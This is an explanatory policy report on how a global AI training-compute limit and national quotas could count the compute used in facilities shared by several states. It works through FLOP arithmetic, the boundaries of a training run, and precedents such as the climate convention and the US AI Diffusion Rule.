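# Counting Compute in Shared International AI Facilities under National Quotas and a Global Training Limit

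## Run limits, national quotas and shared facilities

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could limit compute, the computation used to train AI models. The published drafts that give a number limit the compute used in any single training run. An agreement could also give each state a yearly quota, as climate and fisheries treaties do for emissions and catches. Counting compute against these quotas is harder when several states share a facility. The options include charging the facility's compute to the state where it is located, the states whose researchers use it, a separate allowance for the facility, or whoever controls the finished model. The partners could also combine their quotas to train a model with more compute than the limit permits.

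No treaty of this kind is in force, and none of the drafts described below has a rule for counting shared compute. Anyone writing such a rule has to extend those drafts and borrow from treaties on emissions, ozone and fisheries, whose negotiators faced similar accounting problems.

### Training, weights and FLOP

A current AI model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, of which large models have hundreds of billions. Training is the search for good values for these weights. The computer runs the calculation on an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the result with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Developers call this first and usually largest stage pre-training. In post-training they adjust the same weights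 further, for instance to make the model follow instructions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary, defines a training run broadly enough to cover both stages and any other process that optimises the weights.

A training run produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it or train it further, on other machines and in other countries, without repeating the original run.

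The unit for that work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art of August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak rate of about 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. In real training, chips run well below their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Engineers call the fraction of the peak they achieve utilisation. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers link thousands of chips with fast cables into a cluster that works on one model.

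### One run, a year's total and a facility's capacity

It is easy to slide between three quantities here, since all of them involve FLOP.

The run limit caps the FLOP used to train one model, regardless of who trains it or where. *Close the Gates* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, applies the limit to "the total computation employed in training an individual complete neural network". A national quota caps the total training FLOP counted against one state in a year, across all runs. A facility's capacity is the rate at which its chips can compute, usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

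Capacity turns into FLOP only with time. Take a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 7.9×10^18 FLOP/s

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cluster performs roughly 2.5×10^26 FLOP a year. If the run limit is 10^25 FLOP, a single job using the whole cluster reaches it in about 15 days. The cluster could also spend the year training twenty-five separate models, each exactly at the limit, without violating it. Whether this would exceed a quota depends on the quota's size and which state it belongs to. A larger quota lets a state do more training runs, but the run limit still caps the size of each one.

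Capacity matters mostly for enforcing run limits. Scher and colleagues let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a size they derived from their run limits. Someone cheating with 16 H100s, at 50% utilisation and with shorter 8-bit numbers that double the chips' speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts under their draft, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts.

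### What the drafts limit

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at every cognitive task. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict capability before training, so they limit training compute instead. Their proposed treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, apart from exemptions that its technical body may grant. A state planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, open the code and data to inspection, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

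Under this draft, no party may conduct a run above the limit or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same two duties. An earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, contains substantially the same duties, committing every state party to prohibit civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP. It also commits each state party to report its own large concentrations of hardware. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre proposes that an international agency settle the limits with the signatories, and that the limits then take legal force in each signatory country. All of these leave each state to enforce the limits within its own jurisdiction.

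In a shared facility those duties overlap, and the overlap does no harm. If a firm from one country wants to run an illegal job on a machine in another, the host country must stop it because the machine is on its territory. The firm's home state must also stop it if its jurisdiction covers its firms abroad. Quotas are different because they require adding up the compute used. If both states count the same 10^25 FLOP, their combined total includes it twice, and if each leaves the other to count it, the total omits it. The drafts didn't need a rule for this because they don't require any such totals.

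Under the chip register in Scher and colleagues' draft, each party lists the clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in its own jurisdiction, with their location and the type and number of chips, and updates the list at least every 90 days. The host would therefore list a shared machine, and inspectors would know where its chips are, but they would still have no rule for deciding which country's quota its use counts against.

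### How high a limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four give a compute limit, while the other four concentrate on verification and leave the number open. The four with limits are the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a "pause button" for large-scale training. The last column below applies the arithmetic from the 20,000-chip cluster.

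| Proposal | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Licence, registration or monitoring above (FLOP) | Time for 20,000 H100-equivalents at 40% to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1.5 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 15 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 4 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 4 years |

Al Ramiah and colleagues' 10^25 is the least firm of these figures. They mention it as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, where a developer who crosses it faces closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as that paper's strict limit. Koopmanschap co-wrote both works, so the stricter reading is probably the intended one. Miotti and colleagues' licensing threshold of 10^25 matches the one for the training licence that ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, proposes in a policy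 brief.

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, and much of that gap comes from different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress, so they set their limit at 10^24 FLOP, which by their count 50 to 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. They add a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training of those models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the low figure partly by the strength of current models and the algorithmic progress expected before any agreement takes effect. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP is the top tier in a set of safety rules, with lighter duties at the lower tiers.

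Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall about threefold each year. At that rate, they would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes 10^27 at the start. The drafts therefore provide for revising their thresholds. A quota in FLOP would also need revising, since a fixed yearly total would yield more capability every year.

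For a shared facility, the choice of limit decides how much there is to worry about. Under a ban at 10^27, partners who devoted the whole 20,000-chip cluster to a single model would need four years to break the rule. Under a ban at 10^24 they could do it over a weekend. (Speed may matter as well. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s for *A Narrow Path*, and the peak speed of this cluster is about twice that. If the ceiling applies to a whole cluster, the partners could not lawfully run theirs as one machine.)

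### Adding a quota

None of the four proposals allots compute to states. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest, with a diagram that lists "compute usage quotas" next to chip production limits and access restrictions as an example of a rule governments might write, but they give no amounts or method of division. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in the eight proposals into some thirty categories, which include caps on chip production and reporting of compute use but no national quota on use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals since 2023 and recommends its own compute threshold. It examines five supporting processes (scientific consensus, standards, auditing, verification and incentives), which do not include dividing compute between states.

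Negotiators might still want a national quota. A run limit leaves a state free to train any number of models just below the line, and to learn from each how to do more with the next. Scher and colleagues address that danger by restricting AI research itself, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea. A yearly quota would be a blunter but less intrusive way to slow this progress. It would also give states with few chips a claim to a known share of the total in return for signing. But a quota needs a formula for dividing the total, and every plausible formula (population, current chip stock, equal shares) has obvious losers. It also requires metering many runs that are too small to cause concern.

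Tradable permits, as in emissions trading, are the usual refinement to quotas. The treaty's agency would issue permits, each covering perhaps 10^23 FLOP, up to the sum of all the quotas. A state would surrender permits to cover the training on its account and could sell any it had left over. Compute would then go to whoever valued it most, and a small state could earn money from a quota that it had no chips to use. Trading would change neither the total compute allowed nor the run limit. If the run limit were 10^25 FLOP, a state that bought permits for 10^26 FLOP could train ten models at the limit, but it could not train one at 2×10^25. Rich states might buy up everyone else's permits and undo whatever balance the quotas had struck, so a treaty might cap purchases.

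Trading permits would make the shared facility more contentious, because once permits have a price, counting one state's training against another's quota costs the second state money.

### What governments have agreed

As of early October 2026, governments had not accepted anything close to a global training limit with national quotas. Laws that include compute figures have used them to trigger duties. The European Union's AI Act uses a FLOP threshold this way, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to register models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

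After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue on what Washington calls super intelligence, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A few days later, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press (2026) covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Neither arrangement, as reported, limits or allots training compute. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

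### Why states would share a facility

The case for pooling compute is more developed than the case for quotas. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for a partnership of middle-sized AI powers. (Adrien Abecassis is from the Paris Peace Forum; David Abecassis co-wrote the MIRI draft.) They argue that each country's cost of running a model grows with its number of users, but the cost of training the model doesn't depend on how many people use it, so states can split the training cost and each get the whole model. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster used for it will cost over $20 billion.

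Abecassis and colleagues envision a partnership that would reach the frontier in a world without run limits. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would remove much of that purpose, because no partner would need an enormous cluster to train a single model. There would still be smaller reasons to share facilities. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone for a 20,000-chip cluster would cost about $625 million, a heavy bill for a small state. Their draft also pushes parties to gather chips into few enough places for inspectors to watch, and it includes a procedure for moving chips across borders under supervision. A state with a handful of clusters might find it simplest to install them in a neighbour's monitored facility and use them over the network. This is an inference from the draft, which does not mention joint facilities.

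### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, four states, A, B, C and H, have joined a treaty with a run limit of 10^25 FLOP and a yearly quota for each member. The user states, A, B and C, share a computing facility (the pool) and have divided its time between them. The pool has 20,000 H100-equivalents and runs at 40% utilisation. It is in the host state, H, which supplies the site and electricity but runs no jobs there. The table gives all compute in units of 10^26 FLOP a year.

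| State | Quota | Use outside the pool | Share of pool time | Use inside the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 0.5 |
| H (host) | 0.5 | 0.4 | none | 0 |

The pool's own total is 2.5. A pool of this size is realistic. Abecassis and colleagues put Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, at 24,000 chips, and they expect five planned European "Gigafactories" to have more than 100,000 each by 2027. If those chips matched the H100, one Gigafactory could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

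Three assumptions simplify the arithmetic: the pool only trains models, it runs at the same pace all year, and an hour of pool time yields the same number of FLOP whoever has booked it. A real facility would certainly also run finished models for users, and a training quota would have to exclude that compute.

All four states are within their quotas before the pool's compute is counted. The pool's 2.5 must still be counted, and it is large compared with some of the accounts it might be added to. H has only 0.1 of its quota left. C uses no compute elsewhere, but its fifth of the pool is 0.5, equal to five models at the run limit, and its quota covers only two. A could add its own share and remain slightly under its quota.

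The run limit raises a separate difficulty, because partners training one model together could go well past 10^25 FLOP before any one partner's share of the compute reached that amount. If they divide the chips and each trains a model alone, A needs about 29 days to reach the limit, B about 49 and C about 73. If they use every chip on the same model, they reach it in 15 days, and by then A has used only half of that compute, B three tenths and C a fifth.

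## Measuring the compute in a training run

The arithmetic for the pool depends on measuring the compute in a training run. Developers calculate it either from the chips they used or from the size of the model and its data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods, because the AI Act imposes extra duties above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

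### From the chips or from the model

The hardware method is the one already applied to the pool:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer works out each stretch separately and adds the results.

The other method starts from the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (the usual word for a weight when counting them). It then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes two operations per parameter going forward and four going back:

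FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose state A takes its half of the pool as 10,000 chips and trains a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens. Counting from the model gives the total:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6×10^24 FLOP

Counting from the chips gives the time this should take:

10,000 × 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3.96×10^18 FLOP/s

6×10^24 ÷ 3.96×10^18 ≈ 1.52 million seconds, or 17.6 days

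A knows its own model. The host, H, can see how many chips A used and for how long, but has to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a large database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs. Over that range, 17.6 days on 10,000 chips could be anywhere from 4.5×10^24 to 7.5×10^24 FLOP. Epoch therefore prefers to count from the model when it has the details, but an inspector who does the same is relying on A's description of the model.

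Using both methods is a safeguard. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) lists agreement between them among the ways to verify a declared figure. If A declared 6×10^24 FLOP after keeping its chips busy for 30 days, its utilisation would have been only 23%. That is possible, but an inspector would want to know what else the chips had been doing.

The factor of six holds only for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network, and Epoch counts only the parameters in that part. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token, so putting the full number into the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

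Chips also do work that the formula leaves out. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the formula's multiplier from six to eight, and A's run from 6×10^24 to 8×10^24 FLOP. The Commission excludes this recomputation. That seems right for a run limit, because the repeated work adds nothing to the finished model, but a count from the chips can then exceed a count from the model by a third, even when both are done honestly.

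The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This is reasonable for a threshold that triggers paperwork. Under a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, however, a developer whose true total was 1.25×10^25 FLOP could report 9.7×10^24 and still be within the margin. A treaty could require the top of the estimate's range to stay below the limit. With the same margin, the developer could then report at most about 7.7×10^24 FLOP.

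### Operations on short and long numbers

Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's speed but makes its arithmetic less precise. The Commission tells developers to count every operation as one, regardless of the length of the numbers, as does Epoch in its database. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw count and its 16-bit equivalent. For 8-bit work the raw count is higher, so their rule gives the same result as the Commission's. For 32-bit work, their rule gives twice the Commission's count if the weight of an operation rises with the length of its numbers, as it does in the draft's measure of chip capacity.

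Either rule would catch a developer who switched to shorter numbers to stay under the run limit. Training A's model in 8-bit form still takes 6×10^24 operations, and the switch changes only the training time, to about nine days.

Number format affects the quotas more. The example assumed that the pool's chips work with 16-bit numbers, which gave a yearly total of 2.5×10^26 FLOP. If all the users switched to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the same chips would perform 5×10^26 FLOP. A's use of the pool would double from 1.25×10^26 to 2.5×10^26 FLOP, and with the 1.5×10^26 it uses elsewhere, it would exceed its quota of 3×10^26. So a host that bills by the chip-hour has to record the number format too.

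### Four ways to draw the boundary

Pre-training is only part of the work behind a model, and developers can move compute from it to other work in many ways. The rules compared below differ in which work they count as part of a training run.

Aguirre's accounting appendix for *Keep the Future Human* counts every earlier computation that could have changed a given output of the finished model, including computation by other models that supplied training data. It stops tracing back at the point where a person has significantly changed the input. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) counts all the compute used in the developer's project. The Commission's general rule counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Scher and colleagues count a process if it optimises the weights.

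| Item | European Commission | Aguirre | Casper and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | counts | counts | counts | counts, with a separate ceiling |
| Attempts generated in reinforcement learning | count under the general rule | count | count | probably count |
| Private synthetic data | counts, with discarded samples | counts | counts | no explicit rule |
| Training of a teacher model | excluded | counts | counts, unless the teacher is an open model from others | no explicit rule |
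| Failed and discarded trials | mostly excluded | excluded if a person discarded them | count | large searches over training settings count |
| Number precision | every operation equal | no rule | no rule | raw count or 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |

Some of these entries are inferences from general wording. For example, none of the four mentions rollouts, the attempts a model generates in reinforcement learning.

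### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is the easy case because it changes the weights directly. The one uncertainty is whether a new model's post-training also adds to its pre-training total. Scher and colleagues' draft treats post-training as a separate run and doesn't explicitly say. A run limit on "the total FLOP that may go into one model" has to include both. Otherwise a developer could stop pre-training just short of the limit and continue training the same model as "post-training".

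In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Only the last step updates the weights. For models below its systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, which could be read to exclude the attempts. For the largest models, it counts cumulative compute, which includes the attempts because the model learns from them. However, the Commission excludes the training of separate reward models, which often do the grading.

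A treaty should also count the compute used to generate attempts, since this can exceed the compute used for updates. Generating a token takes only the forward calculation, about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If a developer generates more than three attempts for each one it trains on, generating them uses most of the compute.

### Synthetic data

Developers also use existing models to write training text for new ones. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data if the data isn't public, including the compute for samples the developer discarded. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because all were needed to find the best ten.

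The discarded samples add a lot to the total. Suppose the generating model has as many parameters as the new one and all the samples are the same length. For each parameter and each token of sample length, generating the 100 samples takes 200 operations and training on the ten kept takes 60, for a total of 260. Without the 90 rejects, the total would be 80.

Industry has favoured a narrower count. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the 2024 guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, counts only end-to-end training and leaves out discarded branches. The compute used to generate synthetic data would not count toward the run. One practical reason to exclude it is that a developer that buys answers from another company's model usually can't see how much compute they took. Another is that one dataset may be used to train a dozen models, and counting all of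 its compute toward each model would count the same work twelve times.

Casper and colleagues answer the first difficulty by allowing reasonable estimates, such as those based on the price paid and the market price of compute. They favor counting because developers will shift compute from counted activities to any that are exempt. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how far this could go: a model uses a great deal of compute to reason its way to good answers, a new model of similar size trains on those answers, and the new model then repeats the process. Each generation's training run would look small if the count left out the compute used to produce the answers.

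Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for signs of this loop and found circumstantial evidence. Developers are training smaller models on more text, which makes them cheaper to run, and the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given score has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year (other ways of averaging gave factors from 27 to 32,000). These data don't show whether any company has closed the loop. But if generating data keeps getting cheaper, a treaty that leaves it out will miss a growing part of what goes into a model, and that matters more than the difficulty of the bookkeeping.

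The Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell it from other text on the web. Aguirre's causal rule has no such exemption. Taken literally, it would require a developer to count compute from every model whose writing turned up in a web crawl, unless a person had reworked that writing, and nobody could calculate the total. But the exemption lets a developer publish its synthetic data and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues suggest closing a similar gap by counting open resources that the same developer released recently, for example within six months before the project began. They also treat organisations in a formal partnership as one developer, which might well apply to the users of a shared facility.

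If A's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data took 1.5×10^24 FLOP altogether, its total is now 7.5×10^24, still under the run limit.

### The teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose A's synthetic data came from a teacher that A had trained at home the year before with 5×10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts the compute the teacher used to write the data but excludes the compute used to train it. Aguirre and Casper and colleagues include both:

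6×10^24 + 1.5×10^24 + 5×10^24 = 1.25×10^25 FLOP

The same model is therefore legal if the treaty uses the Commission's counting method, but 25% over the limit if it uses Aguirre's.

The developer of DeepSeek-V3 reported direct costs of under $6 million. Casper and colleagues write that V3 had learned a good deal from DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model, but the reported sum left out R1's training. Similarly, if a run limit left out the compute used to train teacher models, a developer could train a teacher just below 10^25 FLOP and pass what it had learned to a student also just below 10^25.

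However, counting the teacher's compute in full adds the same amount to a student's total whether the student took 1% of its training text from the teacher or all of it. The total also grows with each generation. If every model in a series uses 7.5×10^24 FLOP for its own training and learns from the one before, the second counts as 1.5×10^25 and the third as 2.25×10^25, and the developer has to stop distilling after the first. Someone worried about Ord's loop would want the rule to have this effect, but a developer making small, cheap versions of an existing model would find it absurd. A treaty might exempt students that take only a small share of their training text from a teacher.

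Leaving teachers out of the count is less risky for the EU, because the Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds even if its compute is below the threshold. A treaty that relies only on a compute threshold has no such fallback, so it has more reason to count a teacher's compute, at least when the same developer or one of its partners trained the teacher. The invented treaty will count the compute of those teachers. Teachers that an unrelated developer released openly will be exempt, as they are under Casper and colleagues' rule.

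### Failed trials and the rest of research

Before the final run, developers try out ideas on smaller models, abandon runs that go wrong, and sometimes train several versions to keep the best. The Commission excludes work that helps only through what people learn from it. Aguirre excludes trials discarded on human judgment, so the count depends on whether a person or a program did the judging. If a researcher compares ten trials and keeps one, the other nine are not counted, but if a program makes the same choice, the nine arguably are, because their results helped to determine the model. As developers automate more of this work, more of it would then count toward the run.

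Casper and colleagues count all of it. They accept that grey areas will remain, such as basic research that later feeds into several models.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' R&D compute spending that went on the final training runs of their released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, it was 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). More than three quarters of each company's spending went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

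These are rough estimates from three companies. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and without that model family the share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, while people fix faults or wait between experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Even so, only a very large correction would make the final runs the bulk of the total.

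Casper and colleagues' full count is hard to use for a run limit of 10^25. If the final run is a tenth of all the compute behind a model, applying the limit to the whole project leaves about 10^24 for the final run, which makes the treaty ten times stricter without changing its number. The limit and the rules for what counts toward it therefore have to be set together. Most failed experiments also leave nothing in the weights, and it is often unclear which later model they belong to. It is more workable to leave them out of the run limit but count any trial whose weights or data end up in the final model. Versions trained side by side are harder to decide, but picking the best of ten usually improves a model much less than spending ten times the compute on one, so leaving out the nine rejects probably weakens the limit only a little.

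### When models think for longer

A model can also improve after training by using more compute each time it answers. Reasoning models, for example, write out long chains of working before they reply. Running a finished model is called inference, and training totals don't include the compute it uses. Ord has argued that if inference can replace training, limits on training compute will lose their effectiveness. Erben and colleagues also think that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They recommend using compute thresholds to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, a more modest aim than limiting what models can do.

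Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on published benchmark results, using the best-scoring models at each level of training and inference. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70% using about 111,000 tokens. Models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the same score, about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla's overall estimate is higher than those token counts imply, with a tenth of the training compute requiring about 25 times the inference. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times. In every period studied, gains levelled off after a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also did better at any given amount of inference.

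The models compared differ in age and design as well as in compute, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. One closer comparison is between two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model scored higher at every level of inference. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token.

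On this evidence a run limit still restrains capability, though a model at the limit will do more than one would expect from its training compute. A state with plenty of chips may find it worthwhile to use 14 or 25 times as much compute to run a model if that gets it round a ban. To address this, Aguirre proposes a second limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which anyone may run a model. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at their peak, and the whole pool has a fifth as many, so it could never reach the second limit.

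### Why a quota needs a wider boundary

A run limit can ignore the failed experiments. For a quota, whether it is meant to slow progress or to share out a total, they matter as much as the final runs, because developers use them to find out what works. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns the results could reproduce them for a fraction of the original cost. If A divided its 1.25×10^26 FLOP in the pool the way OpenAI divided its spending, only about 0.12×10^26 would go to final runs. A quota limited to final runs would count about a tenth of A's compute and put no limit on its other research.

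So a quota should include experiments, reward models and abandoned runs. It should also count each operation only once, in the year the chips performed it, which the run limit can't do. Suppose A uses its teacher, trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, to train three students, each with 7.5×10^24 FLOP of its own. Under the run limit, the teacher's compute has to be added to each student's, which brings each student to 1.25×10^25 FLOP. The totals for all four models add up to 4.25×10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed only 2.75×10^25, and the quota should count that lower figure. If A trained the teacher last year, the teacher's compute counts towards last year's quota, even though it still counts towards the run limit for every student.

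A wider boundary makes some of the measuring easier. Nobody has to decide which experiment belonged to which model, and recomputation can stay in the count because the chips performed it. But the treaty still has to separate training and research from ordinary service to users, and synthetic data makes that difficult. A chip generating training text for a new model does the same kind of calculation as a chip answering a customer's question, so even good meters may not be enough to tell them apart without records of where the text went.

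Exempting safety work raises a similar difficulty. Casper and colleagues would not count compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. They acknowledge that developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work, and they ask for a written justification that auditors can check. Developers would be more tempted to mislabel work under a quota with tradable permits, because every exempt FLOP would be worth money.

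Casper and colleagues also want each developer to file an itemised compute report explaining its estimates and exemptions. For the pool, one such report per job could serve both accounts. A would list its pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data, teacher and failed trials on separate lines, with the date and place of each. The treaty's agency would check the run limit by adding up the lines for compute that went into a given model, and charge a quota by adding up the lines for work done in a given year.

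## Charging the host state

The simplest rule charges each state for all training compute performed on its territory, regardless of who owns the chips, who booked them or where the finished model goes. Under this rule, the pool's entire 2.5×10^26 FLOP a year is charged to H, although H runs no jobs there.

Governments already count greenhouse gases this way. Under the UN climate convention, a state's inventory covers the gases released on its territory and in offshore areas under its jurisdiction. If a power station sells half its electricity to a neighbouring country, all of its emissions still go in the inventory of the country where it stands. The pool is similar, since it does its work in H and sends the results abroad. The usual method of estimating emissions multiplies an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by a standard emission factor. The hardware method of measuring compute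 has the same form, with chip-hours as the activity and FLOP per chip-hour as the factor.

### Why territory is attractive

H has police, courts and control over the electricity supply. If a job in the pool is about to pass the run limit, H's officials can enter the building and, if the operator won't stop the job, disconnect the power. A can only order its own researchers to stop, and they may not comply.

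Buildings are also easier to find than users. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of around 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. At 20,000 chips, the pool is large enough for other states to notice if H failed to declare it. Satellite images would not show who is using it, and finding out would mean tracing bookings through subsidiaries and resellers.

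Charging the host state also counts all the compute exactly once. Apart from unusual cases such as disputed land, every machine stands on the territory of only one state. If A splits a training run between the pool and a machine at home, the part run in the pool counts toward H's quota and the part run at home counts toward A's. This works for the quotas, but someone still has to add the two parts together to check the run limit.

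The draft AI agreements already give the host state most of the duties. A party to Scher and colleagues' draft must stop illegal runs, register its clusters, and keep them in declared facilities that are open to inspection and perhaps within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. It must also give 14 days' notice before chips are moved. A territorial quota would add a numerical limit to these duties.

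But a duty to police a site doesn't imply that the site's compute should count against the host. Port authorities inspect foreign fishing boats without counting the catch against their own country's quota. A better argument for charging the host is that it would then have a reason to find out exactly what the pool does, although it would also have a reason to underreport what it found.

### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

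The United States came close to creating territorial compute quotas in January 2025 with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports, issued it. Companies based in eighteen allied countries and territories could buy advanced AI chips for use there with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal. Every other country received an allocation of these chips.

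The allocation was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has 15,824 of these units, so each country could have about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. The bureau planned to add up the chips it had licensed to each destination and refuse further licences once the total reached the allocation. It could double the allocation if a country's government gave security assurances.

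This limited the number of chips in a country, regardless of how much they were used. Running at 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would perform about 6.25×10^26 FLOP a year, but they would use up the allocation even if they sat idle. Each buyer could also import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and since the bureau counted only licensed chips, these orders apparently didn't reduce the allocation.

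Many of the chips in a host country would belong to foreign firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) uses an invented company, ABC, to explain how such chips are counted. If ABC applies for ordinary licences, its chips count against the host country's allocation. If the bureau approves ABC as a "validated end user" that meets its security standards, ABC gets its own allowance and its chips no longer count against the host's. Validated status came in national and universal forms.

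| Owner of the chips | Account charged | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company without validated status | Host country's allocation | About 50,000 H100s for the country |
| National validated end user | Company's own allowance in that country | About 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Universal validated end user, based in the US or an allied country | Company's worldwide capacity | 7% of it in any one country outside the allied group, 25% in all such countries |

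The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the 7% would probably mean hundreds of thousands of chips for some companies. A single validated company could therefore have over six times as many chips in a country as that country's allocation permitted. The territorial count applied mainly to smaller or less trusted owners. If the pool had been in a country with an allocation, it would have used 40% of that allocation, or none if its owners had jointly obtained validated status.

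The bureau also considered more than location in the allied countries, which had no allocation to use up. A buyer there had to certify that it wouldn't, without permission, let companies based outside the group rent enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

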